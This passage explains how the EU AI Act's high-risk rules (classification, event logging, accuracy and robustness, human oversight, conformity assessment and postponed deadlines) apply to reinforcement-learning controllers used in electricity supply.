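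### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Its recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A controller's classification therefore depends on its intended use, since one that prevents cascades could fit this description but one that only reduces energy losses might not.

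The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not specifically require a record of random draws, which investigators would need to replay the decisions of a controller that samples its actions.

The Act also requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects. Its instructions must state its level of accuracy, and it must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup plans. The Act sets no numerical failure rate. The consistency requirement applies to the level of performance, so a controller need not always take the same action in the same state.

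The AI Act does not forbid random action selection. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. Both stochastic and deterministic controllers can meet such thresholds. The Act separately requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Unpredictable output could make this oversight harder.

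The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For systems used in electricity supply, the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A grid operator that buys a reinforcement-learning controller may therefore be the first outsider to examine the evidence for its safety.
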